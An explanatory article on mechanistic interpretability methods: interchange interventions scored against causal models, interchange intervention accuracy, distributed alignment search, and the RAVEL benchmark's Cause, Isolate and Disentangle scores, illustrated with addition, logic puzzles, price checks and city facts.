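# Cause and Isolate Scores: Judging Edits to a Language Model's Internal State Against a Causal Model

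## How a causal model supplies the right answer for an edited network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its output from the numbers inside it. In one standard test, researchers change some of those numbers while a language model is working on a question and check whether the answer changes as it should. To determine what the new answer should be, the framework of causal abstraction uses a second, much smaller model, which consists of a few variables and rules that a researcher writes down as a guess at what the network computes. The researcher makes the same change in the small model, and its output becomes the correct answer for the edited network. Such rules are easy to write for addition or a logic puzzle but not for a restaurant review, where it is much less clear what the edited network should answer.

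### Activations and the residual stream

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token's vector from that vector and the vectors of other tokens, then adds it to the vector. The running total at a token across the layers is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for each possible next token.

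An activation vector is any list of numbers that the network computes while processing an input. Activations vary with the input, whereas the network's weights stay fixed after training. A researcher specifies an activation vector in the residual stream by naming a token and a layer, for instance "the second number in the sum, after layer 15".

### Why reading an activation is not enough

The easiest way to find out what an activation vector contains is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the vector. If the probe succeeds, the vector contains that information, but the network may not use it.

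*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network adds three numbers, i, j and k, and has three internal neurons. The first neuron holds i + j, the second i + j + k, and the third k. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output is a copy of the second neuron, and the first neuron cannot affect it. Yet a probe on the first neuron recovers i + j perfectly, and anyone who suspected that the network adds i and j first and then adds k would wrongly take this as confirmation.

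Something similar happens in networks that were not designed to demonstrate it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) to close nested brackets in the right order. On the harder versions of the task, a probe could estimate how deeply nested a position was, with a correlation of 0.67, but deleting the directions the probe used did not reduce accuracy. When the researchers instead blocked each closing bracket's attention to the bracket it had to match, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 97 percentage points. These models have only two layers. Further tests also suggested that the depth information does help steer attention, so it would be too strong to call it unused.

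The gap is narrower in a full-sized model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Google's Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split its activations into thousands of directions and ranked these by their weight in a truth probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Deleting sixteen directions that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers. Deleting sixteen that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting sixteen random ones flipped 1%. When the team ranked directions using half of the statements and tested somewhat larger sets on the other half, the first two figures were 12% and 8.5%. The probe's directions did affect the answer, but their weight in the probe was a poor guide to how much.

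All this is a reason to intervene by changing the activation and watching the output. Deleting a vector can show that it matters without showing what it represents. To test whether a vector holds a particular quantity, a researcher has to put in a different value of that quantity and know beforehand what the answer should be.

### The carry in 17 + 25

The right answer for an edited network comes from the high-level causal model, a small, human-readable set of variables and rules that a researcher proposes as a summary of the network's computation. Each variable has a set of possible values and a rule that computes its value from other variables. The model is causal because a researcher can override a variable's rule, set its value by hand, and recompute everything that depends on it.

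For two-digit addition, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, propose the procedure that children learn at school. The model splits the two numbers into tens and ones digits and then applies three rules:

- The carry is 1 if the two ones digits add up to ten or more, and 0 otherwise.
- The last digit of the answer is the last digit of the sum of the ones digits.
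- The front of the answer is the sum of the two tens digits plus the carry.

In this example, the base prompt, the input on which the edit will happen, is 17 + 25. The ones digits add up to 12, so the last digit is 2 and the carry is 1. Adding the carry to the tens digits gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the model outputs 42. The source prompt, which supplies the replacement value, is 30 + 47. Its ones digits add up to 7, so the carry is 0, and the output is 77.

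The researcher then runs the causal model on 17 + 25 again, but with the carry set to 0, its value on the source prompt. The last digit does not depend on the carry and stays 2. The front becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. The output, 32, is the expected answer against which the researcher will score the edited network. It is useful because it is not the correct answer to either prompt, so a network is unlikely to produce it unless the edit changed the carry and little else.

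To make the same change in the network, the researcher first has to say where in the network the carry is. This proposed match between a variable of the causal model and a part of the network's activations is the alignment. The part is usually smaller than a whole activation vector, because a single vector is likely to hold many quantities at once. Researchers call the part that they swap a feature, and it may be a set of neurons or a set of directions in the vector. In the illustration that Mueller and colleagues give, the carry aligns with two features of the residual stream at the second number. (A researcher can guess the features or, with a method called distributed alignment search, learn them.)

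To test the network, the researcher runs it on 30 + 47 and records the values of the two features. The researcher then runs it on 17 + 25, replaces the network's own values at the same place with the recorded ones, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. This operation is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching in many papers. If the network now outputs 32, that is one piece of evidence for the alignment. If it still outputs 42, the features probably do not hold a carry that the network uses. An output of 77 would suggest that the swap transferred the source's whole answer.

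The same test shows that the first neuron in the three-number network is idle. If that neuron held i + j for later use, the network's output after the swap would match the causal model's. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), the causal model outputs 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 after the swap, but the network still outputs 6.

### Why the new value comes from a real prompt

A researcher could also overwrite the features with zeros, random noise or a constant. A Stanford AI Lab blog post points out that methods of all these kinds exist, and that the interchange intervention is the special case in which the new value is one the network computed for another actual input. One argument for it is that the feature only takes values that the network itself produces. If a network fails after a researcher injects noise, the cause may simply be that later layers have never processed such values.

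A further reason comes from the definition of an alignment. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses inputs to translate activations into values of the causal model. The network's activation on 30 + 47 stands for "carry 0" because the causal model has carry 0 on that input. An invented vector comes from no input, so it cannot be matched to a carry in this way, and without a carry to set, the causal model cannot supply an expected answer.

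Even when every swapped value comes from a real prompt, a swap can put the network as a whole in a state that no prompt produces. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a tiny network that computes "A and B". It outputs true when the sum of its two neurons exceeds 1. On the input (true, false) the neurons hold 0.45 and 0.05, and on (false, true) they hold 0.05 and 0.5. The causal model has a variable for A, aligned with the first neuron, and a variable for B, aligned with the second. With (true, false) as the base, the swap replaces the second neuron's value with its value from (false, true). The same swap in the causal model makes both variables true, so the expected answer is true. But the network adds 0.45 and 0.5, a pair of values that no input produces, gets 0.95, and outputs false. The network is right on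 all four possible inputs, and the fault appears only when a swap combines values from two of them.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

One successful swap proves little, so researchers run many and report the share that come out as expected. This is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For n pairs of a base prompt b and a source prompt s,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\left[\,N_{b\leftarrow s} = H_{b\leftarrow s}\,\right]$$

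where N with the subscript is the network's output on b after the swap from s, H is the causal model's output after the corresponding swap, and the bracket counts 1 if the two agree and 0 if they do not. Here are five invented swaps of the carry:

| Base prompt | Source prompt | Carry, base → source | Expected answer | Edited network | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25 | 30 + 47 | 1 → 0 | 32 | 32 | yes |
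| 30 + 47 | 17 + 25 | 0 → 1 | 87 | 87 | yes |
| 17 + 25 | 38 + 46 | 1 → 1 | 42 | 42 | yes |
| 52 + 13 | 28 + 34 | 0 → 1 | 75 | 65 | no |
| 64 + 29 | 11 + 24 | 1 → 0 | 83 | 35 | no |

Three of the five match, so the IIA is 3/5, or 60%. In the fourth row the edit had no effect, and in the fifth the network gave the source's answer, but both count as zero. The match in the third row is weak evidence because both prompts have a carry of 1, so the right result is no change, and an edit that does nothing would also pass. With randomly chosen source prompts this happens about half the time. Mueller and colleagues therefore add pairs such as 17 + 75 with 11 + 71, where swapping the carry always changes the answer. They also apply a correctness filter, which drops any pair where the unedited network gets either prompt wrong, so that ordinary arithmetic mistakes do not count as failed swaps. In their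 tests on real networks, the best score for the carry was 65%.

If the base and the source are the same prompt, the swap changes nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy. If the prompts differ, IIA can be lower than accuracy. The "A and B" network has perfect accuracy, but when each of its two variables is swapped for all sixteen ordered pairs of inputs, it gives the expected answer in only 26 of the 32 swaps, an IIA of 81.25%. One training step on a failed swap changed some of the weights by about 0.05 and raised the IIA to 100%.

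The swap is older than the score. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) used it in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* on BERT, an early language model, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed in one word, such as "plants" and "flowers", and some contained "not". Their causal model had one variable, the relation between the two words, and one rule, which reverses the relation if "not" is present. Probes found that relation at 34 of the 36 places they tried, which hardly narrowed the search. The researchers picked one place and ran about seven million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of examples. They then looked for groups of examples within which every swap gave the expected answer. The largest group had 98 of the 2,678 examples, a small share but far more than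 expected by chance.

The 2020 paper described the method as lacking a formal grounding. The 2021 paper with the three-number network grounded it in the mathematical theory of causal abstraction and set out the steps that later studies follow: write the causal model, search for an alignment, and test it with swaps. It still looked for groups of examples with complete agreement. IIA replaced that search with a plain average, which is easier to compute and compare but, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out, does not show where the failures lie. A score of 60% could come from an alignment that works in 60% of cases for every kind of sum, or from one that always works for small numbers and hardly ever for large ones. Even a high score supports the alignment only on the pairs used to compute it, as *PLOT* (2026) states explicitly.

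The only part of the causal model that the formula uses is its output after the swap. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, stress that the variables, the rules and the links between them never enter the score. Suppose one researcher's model computes the carry by adding the ones digits and another's looks it up in a table of a hundred digit pairs. Both models give the same expected answer for every swap, so the IIA is the same, and no number of swaps of the carry can favour one model over the other. The test needs a correct answer for each swap, and a complete causal model is one way to get it. For addition, such a model needs only three rules.

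## Logic puzzles and price checks: distributed alignment search

To test the carry, a researcher first has to find the features that hold it. Trying candidates one at a time soon becomes impractical, because there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons from a layer of 32, and the carry may not match any set of neurons. In 2023 a group at Stanford introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses training to find which part of an activation vector to swap. They developed it on tasks whose rule they knew completely, so they always knew what answer a swap should produce.

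### Same or different

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used a puzzle that psychologists use to test reasoning about relations. The input is four objects in two pairs. The answer is true if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and false if they match in only one. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. The task is called hierarchical equality because the answer depends on whether two equality checks give the same result.

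The obvious causal model has two intermediate variables. "Left" is true if the first pair matches, "right" is true if the second pair matches, and the output is true if left and right have the same value. Suppose the base is (A, A, B, B) and the source is (C, D, E, F). The correct answer for both is true. In the source, left is false. Copying that value into the base leaves right true, so the expected answer becomes false. As with the 32 in the addition example, neither input gives this answer by itself.

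The tiny network had three layers of 16 neurons each (32 in a second version). Each object was a vector of random numbers. After training on 1.92 million examples, the network answered perfectly, even for objects that were not in the training data. Each training example contained only the four objects and the final answer, so the network did not have to work out the two equalities separately.

### A direction instead of a neuron

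Earlier searches assumed that each variable has its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a two-neuron network that computes "A and B". Here is a version with rounder numbers. A and B are 1 for true and 0 for false, and the neurons hold

$$n_1 = 0.8A - 0.6B, \qquad n_2 = 0.6A + 0.8B$$

The network outputs true if 0.2n₁ + 1.4n₂ is greater than 1.5. This sum equals A + B, so the network is right on all four inputs. But each neuron holds a mixture of A and B.

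Suppose the base is (false, true), which gives the neurons the values −0.6 and 0.8, and the source is (true, false), which gives 0.8 and 0.6. A researcher wants to swap A. In the causal model, A becomes true and B is already true, so the expected answer is true.

| Part swapped | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.6 | 0.8 | 1.00 | false |
| Neuron 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.28 | false |
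| Neuron 2 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.72 | false |
| Both neurons | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.00 | false |
| The direction (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.00 | true |

No choice of neurons works, so the last row swaps a direction instead. The position of a pair of activations along (0.8, 0.6) is found by multiplying each activation by the matching number and adding the results. This gives −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 for the base and 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 for the source, which are the values of A on the two inputs. The swap adds (0.8, 0.6) to the base's activations, raising A from 0 to 1. B keeps its value because it lies along the perpendicular direction, (−0.6, 0.8).

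In this example the right direction follows from the network's formula. In a real network nobody knows it beforehand.

### How DAS finds the direction

DAS starts from a causal model and a trained network, and it changes neither of them.

1. The researcher chooses a variable of the causal model, a site in the network (a layer and, in a language model, a token), and a number of dimensions, k.
2. The computer picks k random directions at that site, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Together they span a subspace, and they form the rows of a matrix W.
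3. It carries out an interchange intervention on a base and a source, but swaps only the part of the activation vector that lies in the subspace.
4. It compares the output with the expected answer.
5. It adjusts W slightly so that the expected answer becomes more probable, and repeats the process with other pairs.

Geiger and colleagues describe the swap as rotating the vector, exchanging the first k coordinates and rotating back. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, write the same operation as a single formula:

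$$h = (I - W^\top W)\,h_{\text{base}} + W^\top W\,h_{\text{source}}$$

Multiplying a vector by WᵀW keeps only the part inside the subspace, and multiplying by I − WᵀW keeps the rest. In the two-neuron example, W is the single row (0.8, 0.6). The base vector, (−0.6, 0.8), is perpendicular to this row, so the first term is the whole base vector. The second term is (0.8, 0.6), and the sum is (0.2, 1.4), as in the table.

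Training needs a quantity that changes smoothly as W turns. IIA is unsuitable because it only counts matches, and a tiny turn usually changes none of them. DAS therefore minimises the cross-entropy loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(W) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(b,s)} \log p_W\!\left(H_{b\leftarrow s}\right)$$

where H is the expected answer for base b and source s, and p with the subscript W is the probability that the network gives to that answer after the swap. The loss is zero if every expected answer has probability 1, and it grows as those probabilities fall.

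If the search in the example starts at neuron 1, the direction (1, 0), the weighted sum after the swap is 1.28. Turning the direction by 20 degrees raises the sum to 1.83, which is enough for the output true. The sum peaks at 2.00 after about 37 degrees, where the direction is (0.8, 0.6). If a higher sum means a higher probability of true, minimizing the loss keeps moving W towards this exact direction even after the output is correct.

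### What DAS found in the puzzle network

For the causal model with both equalities, Geiger and colleagues sometimes swapped one variable and sometimes both, each from its own source. They also tried two simpler causal models that solve the puzzle just as well. One has only the left equality as an intermediate variable. The other stores only the identity of the first object and makes all the comparisons in the last step. They compared DAS with a brute-force search over blocks of neighbouring neurons, and with the set of neurons closest to the directions DAS had learned. The table gives the best IIA in the first layer.

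| Intermediate variables | DAS | Brute force | Closest neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right equality | 100% | 60% | 73% |
| Left equality only | 99% | 64% | 60% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 50% | 46% |

The true and false labels were balanced, so guessing would score about 50%. All three causal models give the right answer to every puzzle, but only the ones with equalities match the network after a swap. In the 16-neuron network, the score for both equalities fell with depth, from 100% in the first layer to 57% in the second and 50% in the third, perhaps because the network had by then merged the equalities into one answer.

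The brute-force baseline is weak because it tried only neighbouring neurons, and the 73% in the last column shows that it missed better sets. The 100% for DAS is the best of three training runs, scored on the pairs used for training. Scoring on the training pairs matters little here, because a rotation of 16 dimensions has only 120 free parameters and there were 640,000 pairs, so DAS could hardly have memorised them. However, the 100% came from giving each variable eight dimensions, so that the variables together filled the whole layer. The score was 97% with two dimensions each and 88% with one.

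A subspace that held the two objects of the left pair, rather than just their equality, could also get a perfect score, because swapping it would carry over their equality as well. To test for this, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS again inside the subspace for left equality, looking for the identity of the first object. They got about 51%, which is chance, so the subspace seems to hold the relation without the objects.

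The same check gave a different result for BERT on the sentence pairs from the 2020 study, where one word in each pair differs. DAS again reached 100%, with one subspace for the relation between the two words and another for the presence of "not". But the subspace for the relation split almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word, with an IIA of up to 98%. The network was representing the two words separately at that point and had not necessarily computed their relation. The training-data scores are also less reassuring for BERT, because a rotation of its 768 dimensions has almost 300,000 free parameters and the researchers trained it on at most 24,000 examples.

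DAS can find directions that work by accident if the hidden layer is large enough. Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks with random weights. It could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. Restricting DAS to straight directions is an important safeguard against this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, repeated the puzzle experiment with flexible, curved mappings and got an IIA above 80% in untrained networks.

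### Four explanations of a price check

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, next studied a language model that had not been trained for the task. They used Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. The model is given a lower price, an upper price and an amount, and must say yes only if the amount lies between the two prices. With prices of 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, the answer is "Yes" for 3.50 and "No" for 9.50. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers had also tried logic, mathematics and code, but the open models of the time, with 7 to 30 billion parameters, mostly did tasks with intermediate steps too poorly to be worth explaining.

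Wu and colleagues wrote four causal models, all of which always give the correct answer:

- *Left boundary* has one variable, whether the amount is above the lower price. The last step checks the upper price.
- *Left and right boundary* has a variable for each check, and answers "Yes" if both are true.
- *Mid-point distance* computes the point halfway between the prices, and answers "Yes" if the amount is no further from it than half the width of the range. The variable to swap is the mid-point.
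- *Bracket identity* stores the two prices together as one variable and compares the amount with them at the end.

The four causal models agree on every ordinary prompt but not after a swap. Suppose the base has prices of 2.50 and 7.50 and an amount of 1.50, and the source has prices of 3.50 and 8.50 and an amount of 9.50. Both answers are "No". The source's amount is above its lower price, and moving that "true" into the base changes the expected answer to "Yes", because 1.50 is below the base's upper price of 7.50. Moving the source's mid-point of 6.00 instead gives "No", because 1.50 is 4.50 away from it, more than half the width of the price range (2.50). Moving the source's pair of prices also gives "No", because 1.50 is below 3.50.

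| Causal model | Expected answer in the example | Highest IIA | IIA with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Yes | 90% | about 50% |
| Left and right boundary | Yes, if only the lower check moves | 86% | about 50% |
| Mid-point distance | No | 70% | about 60% |
| Bracket identity | No | 72% | about 60% |

Alpaca appears to compare the amount with each price and then combine the results. Left boundary scored slightly higher, but this is not evidence against a separate check of the upper price, because finding two variables at once is harder than finding one. The checks were clearest around layer 10, soon after the model had read the amount, and again in later layers at the last token of the prompt.

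The 90% is higher than Alpaca's own accuracy of 85%, which can happen when a swap moves the model into a better state than it reached on its own. Wu and colleagues did not restrict the main experiment to prompts that Alpaca answered correctly. When they did, the score for left and right boundary rose from 86% to 88%. The score was still 71% on prompts that Alpaca got wrong, so the model may run the same checks there and narrowly miss the right answer.

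### Learning the size of the subspace

In ordinary DAS the researcher has to choose k. Alpaca's activation vectors have 4,096 numbers, and training a separate set of directions for every possible k would take far too long. Wu and colleagues developed a variant, Boundless DAS, that learns the size as well. It rotates the whole vector and learns two boundaries, b₁ and b₂, between which the rotated coordinates belong to the variable. At first the boundaries are blurred, and coordinate i takes a share

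$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i-b_1}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2-i}{\beta}\right)$$

of its new value from the source and the rest from the base. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the amount of blur. If the boundaries are at 0 and 300, coordinate 350 takes 27% of its value from the source when β is 50, as at the start of training. By the end β is 0.1 and the share is practically zero. Because the shares change smoothly, gradient descent can move the boundaries along with the directions. For the final test each share is set to 0 or 1, which makes the swap an ordinary one.

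When the search succeeded, a variable occupied only 5 to 10% of the vector. In other runs, the boundaries narrowed until no part of the vector was left to swap. The rotation for Alpaca has 16.8 million parameters, and one search took about an hour and a half on a single A100, a data-centre graphics card.

### The same directions on changed prompts

DAS has so many parameters, and the task so few possible answers (two), that DAS might have learned something about the wording of the prompt. To check, Wu and colleagues froze the directions they had found and changed the prompts.

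They trained one set of directions only on prompts with prices of 5.49 and 8.49, then tested it with 2.51 and 5.51. The IIA was 94% on the old prices and 95% on the new ones. They also tried putting irrelevant sentences written by GPT-4, such as "Pigeons love rooftop cinema nights", before the instruction. The IIA for left and right boundary was then 83%, against 86% originally. It was also 83% when the instruction asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". With that change, the alignment got worse in the top layers at the final token, where the model seems to mix the result of the checks with the word it is about to output.

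Results from an untrained model with the same architecture show why these tests matter. On the original prompts, Boundless DAS scored up to 69% on this model, hardly more than the 66% from always giving the most common answer. The researchers could just as easily find directions that made the model output "dog" and "give". The untrained model's score fell to zero on every changed prompt.

The tests make the boundary checks convincing, but the 70% and 72% for the other two causal models are harder to interpret. A middling score can come from a feature that holds only part of a variable. *Bucketing the Good Apples* gives an example with GPT-2 small, an early language model, trained on a logic task of the form "(P and Q) or R". When the researchers used DAS to look for the final answer at an early point in the computation, the IIA was 78%. They then sorted the inputs by which swaps succeeded.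 In one group, "P and Q" was nearly always false, so the answer was nearly always the same as R, and a feature that held only R passed the test there. Swaps between this group and the rest mostly failed.

### Larger models since 2023

A 16-neuron network and Alpaca are far less capable than the models people use now. Huang and colleagues repeated the price check on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which got 96% of the prompts right. They also noticed that when the amount is below the lower price, the model seems to answer "No" without checking the upper price. If so, the two-check rule would still give the right answers, but it would misdescribe what happens inside the model on those prompts.

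Scaling up the search has been slower. The number of parameters in the rotation grows with the square of the vector's length. Wu and colleagues estimated that a model with 176 billion parameters would need a rotation with 205 million, which they considered feasible. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) used Boundless DAS to study how models with 1 to 13 billion parameters choose between "he", "she" and "they". But they judged a full search through the layers computationally infeasible for models with 32 to 72 billion parameters, and swapped the full activation vector instead.

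Swaps themselves work on much larger models. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, scored interchange interventions on Llama-3.1-405B. To narrow a swap to a subspace, they learned which directions to include from a fixed set. This requires training far fewer numbers than DAS, which learns the directions themselves.

### Why these answers are easy to check

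In the equality puzzle and the price check, the rule covers every possible input, so every pair of prompts has an expected answer. Any four objects either match or do not, and any amount is either between two prices or outside them. The causal model is a few lines of code, so Geiger and colleagues could label 640,000 swaps without human judgment, and Wu and colleagues could generate new pairs for each experiment.

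The answers also come from a fixed set, so a program can simply check whether the network's next token is the expected one, such as "Yes". This check sometimes needs adjusting. Llama-3-8B-Instruct often gives an explanation before its verdict, so Huang and colleagues searched up to 98 tokens of its reply for a verdict and dropped replies that had none. Trinley and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the pronouns, because a word like "the" could otherwise be the most probable. However, an IIA of 70% is much less impressive than it looks when there are only two possible answers.

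Even a rule that is easy to compute may be hard to find in the network. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in two versions of a model that writes out additions step by step. In each pair of four-digit problems, swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. On new problems, the edited models gave the expected answer only 1.6% and 12.5% of the time. The expected answers were not in doubt, but a low score like this has several possible causes. Wu and colleagues point out that the variable may be stored in a curved form that DAS cannot capture, or that the network may follow a procedure nobody has thought to test.

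## Facts about cities and people: how RAVEL defines Cause and Isolate

In the addition example, one answer was enough to show whether a swap had moved the carry and little else, because 32 combined the source's carry with the base's digits. The answer to a factual question can't combine the two prompts this way, because it depends on a single fact. Take the base prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and the source prompt "Tokyo is a large city". Swapping a feature that holds the continent should give "Asia". But a full-vector swap, which replaces the whole activation vector at "Paris", should also give "Asia", because it turns Paris into Tokyo. It would therefore get a perfect score on a test made up only of such questions.

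The two edits give different results only when the prompt asks about an attribute other than the continent. If the feature holds just the continent, the network should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French" after the feature is swapped, whereas swapping the full vector makes it answer "Japanese". Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore score each feature twice in *RAVEL*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, once for changing the attribute it is supposed to hold and once for leaving the others alone. The name stands for "Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models".

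### Entities, attributes and prompts

An entity is a named thing, such as a city, and an attribute is a property that has a value for every entity of that type. RAVEL has five types of entity. The numbers in brackets are the counts left after the researchers selected the entities and prompt templates that Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, handles best. The last column is the model's accuracy on that selection.

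| Type | Attributes | Entities | Templates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone | 3,552 (800) | 150 (90) | 97.1% |
| Nobel laureate | field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender | 928 (600) | 100 (60) | 94.3% |
| Verb | definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular | 986 (600) | 60 (40) | 95.1% |
| Physical object | biological category, colour, size, texture | 563 (400) | 60 (40) | 94.3% |
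| Occupation | duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 (400) | 50 (30) | 96.4% |

Huang and colleagues wanted attributes that are related to different degrees. A city's country determines its continent, while its time zone only helps to predict the country. Latitude and longitude are mostly unrelated, although their values look alike.

An attribute prompt mentions an entity and ends where the value of one of its attributes should come next. Some are ordinary sentences, and others are formatted like a data file, with the city filled in and the continent left blank. Many start with a worked example, such as "Toronto is in Canada". An entity prompt, which the researchers took from Wikipedia, mentions an entity without prompting for any of its attributes. The base must be an attribute prompt so that there is an answer to score, but the source can be either kind.

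The copy of the *RAVEL* (2024) code page on ecosyste.ms has an example with an entity prompt as the source. The base is "city to country: Rome is in Italy. Tokyo is in", and the source is the fragment "in what is now southern Vancouver". Left alone, the network should continue the base with "Japan" and the source with "Island". If the researcher swaps the country, the expected answer is "Canada", which, like the 32 in the addition example, is the right answer to neither prompt. (The sentence is evidently about Vancouver Island and not the city, but the network has not read that far when the researcher records the vector.)

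The researchers make the swap at the last token of the entity's name. Llama 2 splits "Paris" into "Par" and "is", so for Paris they edit the vector at "is". The vector at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "Paris is in the continent of", the question comes after the name, so the vector at the name is the same as in "Paris is in the country of". A researcher can therefore make one edit there and see how it affects the answers to several questions. Prompts that start with a worked example are an exception, because the example indicates the question before the name appears.

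Huang and colleagues split the data in two ways to check whether a feature works on new cases. The Entity split uses half of the entities for training, a quarter for development and a quarter for the final test, and keeps the templates the same. A method that has only learned that Tokyo is in Asia will do badly here. The Context split divides the templates and keeps the entities the same, which exposes a method that depends on particular wording. For cities, the final test contains about 15,000 swaps in the Entity split and 33,000 in the Context split.

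The selection for Llama 2 7B filters for correctness, but less strictly than the pair-by-pair filter that Mueller and colleagues use. Huang and colleagues ranked whole entities and whole templates by accuracy and kept the best. This left fewer than a quarter of the cities, and the model still answers about 3% of the remaining city prompts incorrectly. In the part of RAVEL that Mueller and colleagues use, which covers three city attributes, Llama-3.1 8B got 66.5% of the prompts right before filtering and Gemma-2 2B got 70.5%. The scores therefore cover facts that the network reliably gets right, and a feature that works on these may not work on places the network has learned little about.

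### Scoring the swap from Tokyo to Paris

The table shows four tests with Paris as the base entity and Tokyo as the source. The last two columns show what a network that has learned the facts about both cities would output after a perfect full-vector swap and after no edit.

| Base prompt | Targeted attribute | Score | Expected answer | Full-vector swap | No edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in the continent of | continent | Cause | Asia | Asia | Europe |
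| People in Paris speak | continent | Isolate | French | Japanese | French |
| People in Paris speak | language | Cause | Japanese | Japanese | French |
| Paris is in the continent of | language | Isolate | Europe | Asia | Europe |

If the prompt asks about the targeted attribute, the expected answer is the source entity's value. If it asks about any other attribute, the expected answer is the base entity's value. The full-vector swap passes both Cause tests and fails both Isolate tests, while making no edit has the opposite result.

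For a targeted attribute A, the Cause score is

$$\text{Cause}(A) = \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\left[\,N_{b\leftarrow s} = A(s)\,\right]$$

where the sum runs over the n pairs whose base prompt b asks about A, N is the network's output on b after the swap, and A(s) is the value of A for the entity in the source prompt s. The Isolate score uses the same feature but base prompts that ask about each of the other attributes, B:

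$$\text{Isolate}(A) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{B \neq A}\;\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\left[\,N_{b\leftarrow s} = B(b)\,\right]$$

Here m is the number of other attributes, which is five for cities. The Disentangle score is the plain average of the two:

$$\text{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,\text{Cause}(A) + \text{Isolate}(A)\,\right]$$

An entity type's score is the average of Disentangle over its attributes, and the overall score is the average over the five types.

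Isolate compares the output after an edit with the correct value, not with the network's output before the edit. If the unedited network gives the wrong country for a city, an edit that leaves this mistake unchanged fails the test. The filter makes such cases rare. Isolate is also an average over the other attributes, so it can hide a complete failure on one of them. If editing a latitude feature always changed the longitude too, but never the other four attributes, the feature's Isolate score would be 80%.

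Nobody knows in advance how high the scores can go, because a network may store two attributes so that no feature separates them. Huang and colleagues would count this as a finding about how the network organises its knowledge. But we can't tell from a low score alone whether the network stores the attributes this way or the method failed to find the right feature.

### A causal model that is mostly a table

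Huang and colleagues state the labelling rule directly, without writing a causal model. Mueller and colleagues wrote out the model that it implies, for the country, continent and language of a city. It has three steps:

1. Read the entity and the attribute in question from the prompt.
2. Look up the values of all the attributes for that entity.
3. Output the value of the attribute in question.

Let T be the table of facts, e the entity and q the attribute that the prompt asks about. Each attribute a has its own variable with the value T[e, a], and the output is T[e, q]. An interchange intervention on a targeted attribute t replaces that variable's value with T[e′, t], where e′ is the source entity. The output then becomes

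$$\text{expected answer} = \begin{cases} T[e', t] & \text{if } q = t \\ T[e, q] & \text{if } q \neq t \end{cases}$$

Because this is the same labelling rule as before, Cause and Isolate are both interchange intervention accuracies for this causal model. Cause is the accuracy on swaps that should change the answer to the source's value, and Isolate is the accuracy on swaps that should leave the answer unchanged.

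Each attribute variable depends only on the entity. If a researcher swaps in Tokyo's country, the causal model puts Paris in Japan but keeps it in Europe, and its people still speak French. *SAEBench* (2025) uses RAVEL to test sparse autoencoders, which break an activation vector into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and it describes the same goal of putting Paris in Japan while keeping French as the language. It is debatable whether facts that depend on each other should stay fixed like this.

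The lookup model explains little about how the network works. The carry model describes a procedure, but the lookup model specifies only that the network holds each attribute separately and picks out the one it needs, not how it gets from "Paris" to "France". Muratore and Mathis usually determine how an edit should change the answer by measuring the network itself, and they identify RAVEL as the only task where they took this rule from the benchmark.

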